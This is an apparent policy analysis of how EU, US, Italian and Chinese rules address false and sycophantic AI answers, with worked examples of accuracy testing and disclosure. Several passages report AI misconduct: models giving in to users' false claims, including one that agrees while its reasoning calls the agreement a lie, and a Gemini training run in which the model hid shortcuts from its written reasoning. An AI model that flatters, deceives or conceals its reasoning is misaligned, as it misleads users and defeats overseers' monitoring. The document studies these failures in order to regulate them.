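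These duties began in August 2025, four months after the incident. If they had been in force, OpenAI would have had to update its description of the training process, and the new reward might have appeared there. The AI Office could have requested the description, but only a request within a few days would have made any difference.

The duty on systemic risk comes closer to covering flattery. Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that signatories to the Code of Practice must always assess. A model that encourages hundreds of millions of people to act on impulse could arguably pose that risk, but one that accepts a user's wrong sum would not. The duty might therefore have required a test for the most dangerous forms of flattery, and that test might also have exposed the other forms.

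### Testing a model before and after tuning

Rules could instead consider how a modification changes the model's behaviour. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, discusses two options. One is to measure the change directly, by comparing the two versions' abilities or their answers to individual questions. The other is to use a proxy, such as the amount of computing power or data used. The Commission says that a series of studies that includes this one informed its guidelines, which use a proxy.

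In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose keeping a threshold for computing power but adding "consequence scanning", a search for ways in which a modification could create or increase a risk. A small tuning job could then count as substantial if its consequences were serious. In their hypothetical case, a company tunes a model on data that includes several news reports of misconduct at one organisation, and the model then falsely accuses a professor who works there. Such tuning could require very little computing power.

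Under their proposal, the original developer would test the base model in general conditions, and the company that modifies it would test the new version in its intended use. Keeping a copy of the base model would let anyone with access test both versions with the same questions and see which company's work had caused a fault. They also recommend failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that ranks possible failures by how severe, frequent and hard to detect they are. Sycophancy should rank high for difficulty of detection, since the people it misleads often enjoy it.

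Suppose a debt advice service tunes a model to earn high satisfaction ratings. It then runs 1,000 simulated conversations in which a customer objects to correct advice. The original model gives in 80 times, and the tuned model gives in 240 times. The service has good evidence that its tuning caused the increase, and it can change the reward before any customer takes bad advice.

If both versions gave in 240 times, the comparison would show no harm from the tuning, even though nearly a quarter of the customers got bad advice. The comparison also works only if someone tests for the right fault. OpenAI compared both versions of GPT-4o in its A/B test, but it measured how much people liked them.

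### Letters and lawsuits in the United States

In December 2025, 42 US state and territorial attorneys general wrote to AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Their demands covered safety testing and staff incentives, which both had some bearing on what went wrong at OpenAI. A required sycophancy test would have given the uneasy testers a score to weigh against the A/B results. Incentives matter because a manager whose bonus depends on engagement has a reason to release a flattering model. Yang and colleagues point out that developers tend to benefit when such a model keeps people engaged, while users bear most of the risk.

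A letter imposes no legal duty, but attorneys general can also sue. Eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), published by Tech Policy Press. They allege the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

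Such suits can influence tuning, because a developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. But when a claim is about how the developer presented its product, the developer can comply either by making the model less sycophantic or by describing the model's faults more honestly and leaving them in place.

### What a sycophancy test would have to catch

A test that stops after one or two objections can miss most of the problem. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had an AI program play a stubborn user who believed something false and kept finding new arguments for it. The conversations lasted up to 25 turns and covered 100 questions containing a false assumption. These are the shares of questions on which each commercial model ended up asserting the falsehood:

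| Model | Within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |

The figures include 2 to 8 questions per model on which the model failed to state the correct position at the start. Without these, the models gave up initially correct positions on 63 to 91 of the 100 questions. The simulated user never conceded anything, so the test was harsher than most real conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the answers, including its own, and agreed with a human judge on 86% of a sample from this part of the test. Newer models may do better, but flattery had not disappeared with the rollback of GPT-4o.

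Where the researchers could read a model's reasoning, it often still contained the right answer when the model gave in. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal and held to this for several turns, then agreed with the user on the twelfth, while calling the agreement a lie in its reasoning. Across the turns Tang and colleagues analysed, the reasoning still contained the correct position 50% to 89% of the time. More accurate training data would not have prevented these failures.

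A test also has to include users who are right. If it counts only how often a model abandons a correct answer, a model that never changes its answer gets a perfect score. The developer would also need to report how often the model accepts valid corrections.

A model's written reasoning would help an inspector distinguish flattery from ignorance, but only if training has not taught the model to leave things out. Google described how this can happen in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An inspector who read only the reasoning would therefore have overestimated the improvement.

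Google's example concerned shortcuts, but a penalty for sycophancy could plausibly have a similar effect. If a developer penalised DeepSeek's model for writing that agreement would be a lie, the model might learn to stop writing this but continue to agree. A duty to reduce sycophancy should therefore require developers to measure what the model does when users are wrong, preferably with questions they have not used in training, and to disclose whether any part of training rewarded or penalised the written reasoning.

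### Verdicts

The EU verdicts below assume that the current rules had already been in force in April 2025.

| Duty or proposal | Verdict on the GPT-4o update |
|---|---|
| EU threshold for companies that modify a model | Does not apply, because OpenAI updated its own model |
| EU duty to keep documentation up to date | Only creates a record |
| EU duty to assess and reduce systemic risk | Does not apply to ordinary flattery; may act on the cause if the flattery counts as harmful manipulation |
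| Chinese checks on the accuracy of sample answers | Probably does not apply to users' thumbs-up clicks |
| Hacker and Holweg's tests before and after tuning, if extended to developers' own updates | Acts on the cause, if the tests cover sycophancy |
| Safety testing of the kind the attorneys general demanded, if it became law | Acts on the cause, if a bad result delays the release |
| State claims about how OpenAI presented ChatGPT | Limits the harm, unless the threat of liability leads to better training |

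The condition about delaying the release matters because OpenAI's testers had noticed before the launch that something was off, but nothing in the company's process required it to investigate before going ahead.

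## EU duties on high-risk systems: accuracy, human oversight and monitoring

EU law sets stricter duties for some uses of AI than any OpenAI faced in April 2025. A company that sells a high-risk system will have to test it before release, make it accurate enough for its purpose, let people overrule it and track how it performs in use. These duties come closer than anything else in the AI Act to requiring correct answers. But they start to apply in December 2027 at the earliest and cover only a small part of what people use language models for.

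### An assistant for a benefits office

Suppose a software company sells an assistant to a public office that decides disability claims. The assistant runs on a language model licensed from a large developer. A claimant's file may contain 80 pages of forms, payslips and doctors' letters. The assistant condenses each file into about ten statements and flags claims that look inconsistent.

One claimant stopped work in March 2025. Her file also mentions sick leave in March 2024, and the assistant writes that she stopped work in March 2024. It flags her claim because her payslips continue for another year. An officer opens an investigation, and her first payment arrives two months late.

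Under the Act, the software company is the provider of this system and the office is the deployer. The model's developer supplies a component, and the rules for general-purpose models mainly require the developer to document it.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes evaluating people's eligibility for essential public benefits. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that flags applications for investigation belongs on the list even if a case handler then takes over, because a flag can delay or suspend a payment. Adding a human to the process does not by itself exempt the provider from the rules, because the system's purpose stays the same.

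Without the flags, the assistant might be exempt. The Act exempts systems that perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, unless they profile people, for example by predicting who will commit fraud. One exempt example on the European Commission's *Essential Services* page is a tool that summarises medical reports for a case handler, who must still review the relevant information before deciding. A chatbot that gives the handler facts such as the claimant's age is also exempt, but one that answers legal questions about a particular claim is high-risk.

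This distinction between stating facts and evaluating them poorly matches how language models fail. A wrong age can decide a pension claim by itself, and in the example the damage began with a wrong date. The exemption also assumes that handlers will reread the original reports, but an office that buys a summariser probably wants its staff to read less.

The company could not avoid the rules by selling the summariser and the flagging tool as separate modules of one setup, because the draft treats components that together influence a decision as a single system. But a company that sells only a summariser decides for itself whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasoning and show it to the authorities if they ask.

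### Testing and data before the sale

Article 9 requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to reduce them through design as far as technically feasible. The provider must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set beforehand. For example, a threshold might allow at most 2% of summaries to contain an error that could affect the claim.

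The company controls several causes of error at this point. It can have the assistant compare dates across documents, link each statement to the page it came from, and mark illegible pages as unclear instead of guessing their contents. A test on files with more than one employment date would probably have exposed the mistake in the example.

The company chooses the threshold, and could choose 12% instead of 2%. No outside body has to approve the choice before the system is sold. Of the high-risk uses on the Act's list, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, currently involve outside assessors.

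Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Suppose the company tunes the model on 5,000 old files with summaries written by officers, and 4% of those summaries contain a false statement. The model is then trained on 200 summaries that don't match their files. The company can find and correct them, so the duty addresses one cause of unsupported answers. The test files should also include the handwriting, poor scans and translated letters that the office receives, because a test on neatly typed files would overstate the assistant's accuracy.

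Responsibility for the data behind the licensed model is less clear. Article 10 covers systems that "make use of techniques involving the training of AI models with data". Every language model depends on such training, so under a literal reading the software company could be responsible for trillions of words it has never seen. A narrower reading covers only the data the company itself uses, which is just its test data if it does no training.

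The narrower reading is much more practical, but it only requires the developer to document its pretraining data, and nobody has to correct errors in that data. This gap matters less for a summariser than for a chatbot that answers from what it learned in training. The claimant's correct date was in the file, and the model might still have got it wrong with cleaner pretraining data.

### What counts as accurate

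*Article 15* of the AI Act, as published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state the level of accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. The article does not specify a minimum level or a metric, and it requires the Commission only to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods.

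Accuracy is fairly easy to define for a program that sorts letters by postcode, but harder for one that summarises files. Two good summaries of the same file may not share a single sentence, so the provider has to decide what to count when measuring accuracy.

Suppose the company checks 1,000 summaries of ten statements each and finds 100 false statements:

| What the company counts | Calculation | Error rate |
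|---|---|---|
| False statements | 100 / 10,000 | 1% |
| Summaries with an error, if no summary has more than one | 100 / 1,000 | 10% |
| Summaries with an error, if errors fall at random | 1 − 0.99¹⁰ | about 9.6% |
| Summaries with an error, if all the errors are in ten summaries | 10 / 1,000 | 1% |
| False details, if each statement contains three and each false statement has one wrong | 100 / 30,000 | about 0.3% |

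In the last row, "she stopped work in March 2025 because of a back injury" counts as three details (an event, a date and a cause). A provider could therefore cut its declared error rate from 10% to 0.3% by changing what it counts, without changing the output. The share of summaries with an error is the most useful figure for claimants, because one false statement can be enough to stop a payment.

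None of these rates includes omissions. If a summary leaves out a specialist's letter, every statement in it may be true and the claimant may still lose her benefit. Counting only false statements would also reward an assistant for writing five vague statements instead of ten specific ones. To prevent this, testers need a list of the facts each summary should contain, and someone has to read the whole file to write that list.

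The flags have clearer right and wrong answers, but a single accuracy figure can mislead here too. Suppose 20 of 1,000 claims are irregular, and the assistant flags 50 claims, including 15 of the irregular ones. It has classified 960 claims correctly, so its accuracy is 96%, but a system that never flagged anything would score 98%. The 96% figure also does not show that 35 of the 50 people flagged, or 70%, face an investigation for no good reason. The instructions should therefore give the number of false flags and missed cases separately.

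European standards were supposed to help with such choices. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially recognised, authorities presume that the provider meets the corresponding requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, but the standards bodies missed the first deadline in April 2025 and a second in August 2025.

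The first standard, published in October 2026, covers quality management, or how a company organises its work. The rest, including those on accuracy and data quality, were still in development. Even a finished accuracy standard might specify how to measure errors without setting a limit on them, because an error rate that is tolerable for sorting letters would be far too high for deciding someone's income.

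In the meantime, the requirement that accuracy be "appropriate" still has some legal force. A national authority could reasonably decide that errors in 10% of summaries are too many for a benefits office and order the provider to improve the system. But the provider can't know in advance what error rate the authority would accept, and might reasonably have thought that 5% was good enough.

Article 15 also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, and mentions fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this. The assistant's fail-safe could be to abstain. For example, when two documents give different dates, it could report both and let the officer decide which is correct.

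The same duty could also help stop an error in one summary from carrying over into later ones. If the office stores each summary in the claimant's file, the assistant will read it the next time it summarises that file. The false date then looks like part of the evidence, and a later summary that repeats it will be faithful to its source. Article 15 has a rule on such feedback loops, but only for systems that continue to learn in use. The assistant doesn't, so the company would have to prevent the problem under the general duty on resilience, perhaps by excluding old summaries from the documents the assistant reads.

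### Can an officer catch the mistake?

Human oversight limits the harm from the assistant's errors if officers notice them before acting on them, but it does not change what the assistant writes. *Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively and interpret, disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the office to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

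How much they catch depends heavily on the time available. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 summaries contain a false statement, reading a full file takes 30 minutes, and checking one statement against the page it came from takes 20 seconds.

| What officers do besides reading the summary | Extra time per 1,000 claims | Faulty summaries they could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | Few, because a wrong date looks as plausible as a right one |
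| Read one file in five, chosen at random | 100 hours | About 20 of 100 |
| Check every statement against a linked page | About 56 hours | Up to 100, but they would miss most omissions |
| Read every file | 500 hours | Up to 100, and omissions too |

Having officers read every file would remove most of the reason for buying the assistant. Links to the source pages make it practical to check the summary's statements thoroughly, but only the provider can build them into the product. A button for rejecting the summary is of little use to an officer who cannot quickly tell that the summary is wrong. A provider could still argue that the button is enough, because Article 14 requires "appropriate human-machine interface tools" but does not mention links.

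Article 14 requires providers to enable the people who oversee a system to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe the division of responsibility for this bias between providers and deployers as asymmetric. This is a weakness, because the deployer controls the workload. An officer with four minutes per claim can't check an 80-page file, however well she understands automation bias. Arguably, the "support" the deployer owes her under Article 26 includes enough time, but the article sets no minimum.

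The Act's general duty on training has weakened. Until July 2026, providers and deployers had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They now have to take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The stricter requirement that people who oversee high-risk systems be competent still applies.

Sharma and colleagues' evidence that people struggle to judge answers about harder misconceptions may be too pessimistic for officers, who can check the file.

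An office could test its human oversight by planting errors. Suppose it adds 50 false statements to otherwise correct summaries and its officers find 30 of them, or 60%. If they also find 60 real errors over the same period, there were probably about 100, and the officers missed about 40. This estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. The office must also remove any planted errors that officers miss before it decides the claims. The Act doesn't explicitly require such a test, but without one an office can hardly know whether its oversight is effective.

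One provision of Article 26 can prevent errors directly. It requires the office to make sure that the input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If a clerk forgets to scan the employer's letter with the final date of work, improving the model will not put that date in the summary. The office can easily prevent this by checking that each scan is complete.

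### Help from the model's developer

The software company can't retrain the licensed model. If the developer's tuning rewarded guessing, the company can add instructions and checks around the model, but it needs the developer to tell it about the weakness.

Article 25 requires the company and the developer to sign a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other assistance that the company needs to comply fully with its own duties. The current text is in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final version of the Digital Omnibus on AI, which also allows authorities to fine companies that break this rule.

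A useful agreement would include error rates on long documents and require the developer to give notice before changing the model. Suppose the company declares that 3% of summaries contain an error, and the developer then replaces the model with a version that writes better prose but confuses dates more often. The declared figure would then be wrong, and the company might not know why complaints had increased. With a month's notice and access to both versions, the company could repeat its test before switching.

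The duty to make an agreement does not require the developer to fix anything, and a small software company may have little power to negotiate. But the company's legal position is stronger than under the general-purpose rules, because the assistance must be enough for it to meet its duties, including the duty on accuracy. If a developer refuses to reveal anything about its model's errors, the company can argue that the refusal breaks the law.

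Article 25 treats open models oddly. It exempts suppliers of open-source tools and components from the written agreement, but not suppliers of open-source general-purpose models. On paper, a developer that lets anyone download its model may need an agreement with every company that builds a high-risk system on it. The model's licence might serve as the agreement for basic information, but it would not provide much technical assistance.

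### Learning from errors in use

Article 72 requires the provider to actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. This could help the provider address the causes of later errors. For example, if officers corrected employment dates in 40 summaries last month, the provider can look for a pattern in the errors, add a check and see whether the number of corrections falls.

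Most of the evidence is at the office, though. Deployers must monitor the system and inform the provider where relevant, but the files contain medical records that the office may not be allowed to share. The office could instead record the type of each error, the statement in the summary and whether the correct information was in the file, without naming the claimant. That would be enough to distinguish a misread date from a page missing from the scan.

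Errors that officers don't notice will not appear in these records. Claimants are unlikely to report them either, because they may never see the summary. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives an application for public benefits as an example of a decision where it may be hard to tell whether an AI system has unfairly disadvantaged someone. A provider that relied only on officers' corrections could mistake careless review for a good product. Checking a random sample of summaries against the full files each month would avoid this.

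The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027. It originally had to make a common template legally binding. The change lets providers adapt their plans to their products, but their monitoring results may be harder to compare if one provider counts faulty summaries and another counts faulty statements.

Article 73 sets stricter rules for serious incidents. The provider must normally report one to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. Serious incidents include serious harm to a person's health and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A wrong date that an officer corrects is not a serious incident. A two-month delay in payment probably isn't one either, unless it seriously damages the claimant's health or results from something like unlawful discrimination. So for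 most errors in summaries, the provider's own monitoring matters far more than incident reports.

### The same question in a general chatbot

Suppose the claimant had first pasted her documents into a general chatbot that runs on the same model and asked whether she qualified. The chatbot confuses the same two dates and tells her she doesn't qualify. She never applies, so no officer sees her file and no provider has a correction to analyse.

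None of the high-risk duties cover this answer, because the use on the Act's list involves systems intended for public authorities or others acting on their behalf, and the chatbot's provider intended it for general use. Since August 2026 the chatbot has had to tell her that she is dealing with an AI, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports, but she already knew that. Her loss could be larger than in the first example, where she had a decision to challenge and an officer who could correct the file.

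One argument for the distinction is that a public office has power over the people whose claims it decides, and they can't choose another office. Another is that a chatbot's provider can't test every question that hundreds of millions of people might ask. Neither argument makes the chatbot's answers more reliable, and the provider could still test common questions, such as those about benefits, medicines and tenancy.

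If the office itself started using the general chatbot to assess claims, it would change the chatbot's purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. It would then have to do the risk management and accuracy testing. The chatbot's original provider would normally have to help by supplying documentation, information about known limitations and access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. An office that ignored such a statement would still have all the duties of a provider but no right to this help.

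### The postponement

Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus took effect six days earlier and moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including public benefits. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

In the amending law, the European Parliament and Council give two main reasons for the delay: the standards were late, and so were the national authorities and the arrangements for assessing systems. They concluded that keeping the original date would have increased compliance costs too much. This is a fair point for a small company, which could spend a lot on its own way of measuring accuracy and then have to redo the work when a standard appeared.

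However, much of the work does not depend on a standard. A provider can already compare 500 summaries with their source files, and an office can check its scans. The delay leaves claimants without these safeguards because institutions missed their own deadlines. The new dates are also fixed, so providers may face the same uncertainty in December 2027 if the accuracy standard is late again.

For existing systems, the delay can be much longer. If the company sells its assistant before 2 December 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design, the duties don't apply on that date. Because the office is a public authority, the company and the office must instead comply by 2 August 2030. Until then, the company can keep selling the same version to other offices, because the deadline depends on when the first unit of that type went on the market.

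This gives the company a reason not to change the assistant, because replacing the underlying model could count as a significant change in design and bring all the duties into force at once. Yet a newer model may be the best way to reduce errors. Models have improved greatly at factual recall over the past year. Summarising is a different skill, but a company that keeps a 2027 model until 2030 will probably keep some errors it could have removed.

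### Verdicts

These verdicts concern a false statement in one of the assistant's summaries and assume that the high-risk duties already apply.

| Duty | Who must act | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Manage risks and test before sale (Article 9) | Software company | Acts on the cause, if the company sets a demanding threshold |
| Use suitable data (Article 10) | Software company | Acts on the cause for errors in its own tuning data; probably does not apply to the developer's pretraining data |
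| State accuracy and limits in the instructions (Article 13) | Software company | Limits the harm, if officers learn which statements to check |
| Enable human oversight (Article 14) | Software company | Limits the harm, if officers can check statements quickly |
| Reach an appropriate level of accuracy (Article 15) | Software company | Acts on the cause, but with no fixed minimum |
| Agree on information and assistance (Article 25) | Software company and model developer | Acts on the cause, if the company learns of a weakness that it can design around |
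| Supply relevant input data (Article 26) | Benefits office | Acts on the cause, when the error comes from missing or unsuitable documents |
| Assign competent people to oversight (Article 26) | Benefits office | Limits the harm, if they have enough time |
| Monitor performance (Article 72) | Software company | Acts on the cause of later errors, if someone detects the earlier ones |
| Report serious incidents (Article 73) | Software company | Does not apply to most errors; otherwise limits the harm |

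For the same false statement in the claimant's own chatbot conversation, the verdict in every row is "does not apply".

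## What sellers must tell users and buyers about errors

A company with no duty to make its answers accurate can still break the law through what it tells customers about them. The EU will not require providers of high-risk systems to declare the systems' accuracy until December 2027 at the earliest. But consumer law already covers what a seller claims and what it leaves out. Texas has acted against a seller's claim, and Italy has acted against an omission. A large buyer can also require disclosure in its contracts, as the US federal government has done.

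Because disclosure does not change a model's answers, it helps only if users rely less on the wrong ones or buyers choose a more accurate product. The information must therefore be specific enough to act on.

### An advertised error rate in Texas

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. It had produced more than 5.4 million summaries for its clients, and at least four major Texas hospitals used the product, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Healthcare Dive reported that the company advertised hallucination rates below 0.001% for "critical" errors and below 1 in 100,000 for "severe" ones. These two limits are equal, although a buyer might expect the rates for critical and severe errors to differ.

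In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies over the error rates it advertised for its products. He called the settlement the first of its kind. His office considered the figures "likely inaccurate" and thought they might have deceived hospitals. Pieces paid nothing and signed an assurance of voluntary compliance, a written promise that ended the case without a trial. If the company advertises such a figure, it must explain what the figure means and how it was calculated. It must also tell customers about known ways its products could cause harm.

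The promise lasts five years, but the attorney general can rescind it after one year at the company's request. No court decided the dispute, and Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes its rate was accurate.

### What it takes to support one in 100,000

Suppose the true rate of critical errors were 1 in 100,000. The chance that n randomly chosen summaries contain none would be (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ, or about e^(−n/100,000). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower, the company must find no critical errors in a sample large enough that this chance is at most 5%. The smallest such sample is about 100,000 × ln 20, or about 300,000 summaries.

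Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three: after n checks without an error, the rate is probably below 3/n. A clean check of 10,000 summaries sounds impressive, but it supports only a rate below 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the advertised figure. If the checkers do find errors, the company needs a larger sample:

| Critical errors found | Summaries needed to support a rate below 1 in 100,000 |
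|---|---|
| 0 | About 300,000 |
| 1 | About 474,000 |
| 2 | About 630,000 |
| 5 | About 1,050,000 |

At five minutes per summary, checking 300,000 would take 25,000 hours, or more than a dozen people working full-time for a year. A second AI model could screen the summaries first, but the company would then have to know what share of errors it misses. If it misses one in five, the minimum number of summaries rises to 375,000.

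It takes less work to count the errors that doctors report while using the product. But if doctors notice and report only one critical error in twenty, 5.4 million summaries with no reported critical errors provide about as much evidence as 270,000 careful checks, which is slightly too few.

The definition of an error matters as much as the sample size. A company's reviewers might check 300,000 summaries and find false statements in 6,000 of them. They might judge that 600 of these could have affected treatment, but that none meets the company's definition of "critical". The company could then truthfully advertise a critical error rate below 1 in 100,000, even though one summary in 50 contains a false statement and one in 500 contains one that could affect treatment.

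Fierce Healthcare also reported Pieces' view that the industry has no common system for classifying hallucinations by risk. That is a fair reason for Pieces to invent its own categories, but it makes publishing the definitions more important. A hospital that saw all three rates could decide how carefully its doctors should read the summaries.

The settlement mainly requires Pieces to be honest about the figures it chooses to advertise. The company could therefore comply by advertising no error rate at all, which would remove a doubtful figure without giving hospitals a reliable one.

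### DeepSeek's warning in Italian

Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a case against the Chinese developer DeepSeek on 2 April 2025 for telling users too little. DeepSeek did not respond to the notice, so the authority published it in its bulletin in June. The authority's decision, AGCM (2025), is dated 16 December, and Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek* (2026) reported its publication on 5 January.

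DeepSeek already displayed "Generated by AI, for reference only" below the input box. The warning was in English even when the user wrote in Italian, and it did not mention that answers could be wrong. DeepSeek argued that its users were well enough informed, and that no company had found a way to eliminate hallucinations. The authority accepted the second point. It closed the case without finding an infringement, in return for binding commitments.

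Most of the commitments concern warnings. DeepSeek must now show users a permanent notice in Italian saying that AI generated the content, that it may contain inaccuracies and that they should always check it. It must also put this notice on the registration page. Answers on sensitive subjects, such as medicine, law and finance, carry a further reminder to check them. DeepSeek also agreed to translate its terms of use, which explain hallucinations in more detail. According to AGCM, this would be the first version of the site adapted for any country.

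The fourth commitment goes further, because DeepSeek promised to reduce hallucinations. DeepSeek's *Formulario impegni* (2025), the document its lawyers submitted, describes measures at three stages:

- in pretraining, filtering out low-quality data
- in tuning, using specially written questions and answers and a reward model that penalises hallucinated answers
- in deployment, giving the model access to live web search and favouring authoritative sources.

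In principle, these measures address several of the main causes of false answers. A reward model that penalises fabrication discourages guessing, although it is unclear from the document whether "I don't know" earns any reward. But much of the text is in the past tense. DeepSeek "has built" the questions and answers, "has optimised" the reward model and "has equipped" the model with search. If these measures were already in place, the company could keep this part of its promise largely by carrying on as before.

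Another limitation, which AGCM noted, is that DeepSeek searches the web only if the user switches the search function on, and otherwise relies on what it learned in training. A user who never switches it on therefore gets no benefit from the authoritative sources. AGCM was responding to Italy's communications regulator, which had claimed that DeepSeek works like a search engine and so falls under the EU's Digital Services Act.

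The commitments also lack a starting error rate, a target and an agreed test. AGCM could have required DeepSeek to ask the model 1,000 factual questions in Italian before and after the changes. With that many questions, a fall in wrong answers from 12% to 9% would have been just large enough to distinguish from chance. Without such a test, neither DeepSeek nor AGCM can easily show whether the promised reduction happened.

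If DeepSeek breaks its commitments, the authority can fine it between €10,000 and €10 million, reopen the case, and, after repeated breaches, suspend its business for up to 30 days. The authority gave DeepSeek 120 days from notification of the decision to report that it had carried out the commitments, which have no end date. It takes seconds to see whether a banner is missing, but checking whether DeepSeek improved the training would require access to the company's records.

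AGCM closed two similar cases, against the French developer Mistral and NOVA AI, an app that gives access to several companies' chatbots, on terms that dealt only with information. According to AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on "hallucination" risks* (2026), NOVA AI agreed to make clear that it passes on the chatbots' answers without combining or processing them. The disclosure is useful because users who think an app compares several models' answers may trust the result more than they should.

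### Which warnings help

A permanent banner can correct a general misunderstanding, such as the belief that a chatbot looks everything up, but it doesn't show which answers need checking.

Suppose a user receives 100 answers, five of them wrong, and has time to check ten. If every answer carries the same banner, the user has to choose at random and will find half an error on average. Now suppose the chatbot marks 20 answers as uncertain, and these include four of the five wrong ones. A user who checks ten of the marked answers will find two errors on average, four times as many.

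DeepSeek's reminder on medical, legal and financial answers is a partial improvement. It directs attention to the subjects where an error could do the most damage, but it appears whether the dose in a medical answer is correct or invented.

Some experimental evidence suggests that a warning within the answer affects behaviour. In a 2024 experiment, Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, with or without replies from an imaginary AI search engine. When the replies expressed doubt in the first person, with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and gave more correct answers, though they still accepted some wrong replies. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

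The experiment tested expressions of doubt attached to individual replies, so it is not evidence for banners like DeepSeek's. It does suggest regulators should care about wording, because a small change in phrasing made a measurable difference. The benefit depends on expressions of doubt appearing mainly in replies that are likely to be wrong. A law that only required more of them could lead users to reject correct answers too, and eventually to ignore the phrase.

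### Truthfulness as a condition of federal contracts

The US government buys language models for its own staff and can refuse to pay for unreliable ones. An executive order of July 2025 required the models it buys to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The White House budget director set out the details that December in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), usually called M-26-04. It requires agencies to put both principles into every new contract for a language model.

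The first principle, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". This is unusually close to a duty to abstain. The second principle prohibits developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

Agencies must request at least four things from a vendor:

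- its policy on acceptable uses
- a summary document about the model, the system or the data
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

The summaries often include benchmark scores, but M-26-04 does not require any particular one. An agency that wants more can ask what the developer did in training to affect factual accuracy, and how the model's standing instructions deal with incomplete information. It can also ask for accuracy scores on ambiguous and straightforward questions. These requests are better than any in the EU's documentation for companies that build on a model, but agencies may choose not to make them.

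Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy (2026) passed the principles on to its purchasing staff in May. M-26-04 exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon issued purchasing guidance on both principles in October. M-26-04 expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

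An agency judges compliance largely from the vendor's own documents. M-26-04 contains no test of truthfulness and no maximum error rate. An agency can end the contract if it identifies a violation and the vendor refuses to correct it. A vendor that keeps promising corrections may therefore be fairly safe from termination.

An agency could still write its own test. Suppose it picks 200 questions that its travel regulations leave unanswered or answer inconsistently, and 800 that they answer clearly. A model that expresses doubt on 180 of the first group and 20 of the second would be useful to staff. One that expresses doubt on all 1,000 would always acknowledge uncertainty where it exists, but it would not help anyone plan a trip.

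### Who decides what is true?

Hickok's main complaint in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026) is that vendors evaluate themselves. Hickok, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, also objects that language models have no mechanism for determining what is factual, so it is unclear how they could meet a requirement to be factual. This objection is overstated, because models can consult documents, and Nguyen and colleagues found that even small models contain usable information about whether a question is answerable. A contract can also require fewer false answers without requiring a model to recognise every one.

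Hickok's objection to the reporting system is stronger. Users' complaints go to the vendor, which has an interest in dismissing them, and other users may never hear of the problem. Agencies must also have a process for their staff to report violations, but M-26-04 does not require them to publish those reports or send them to an independent body.

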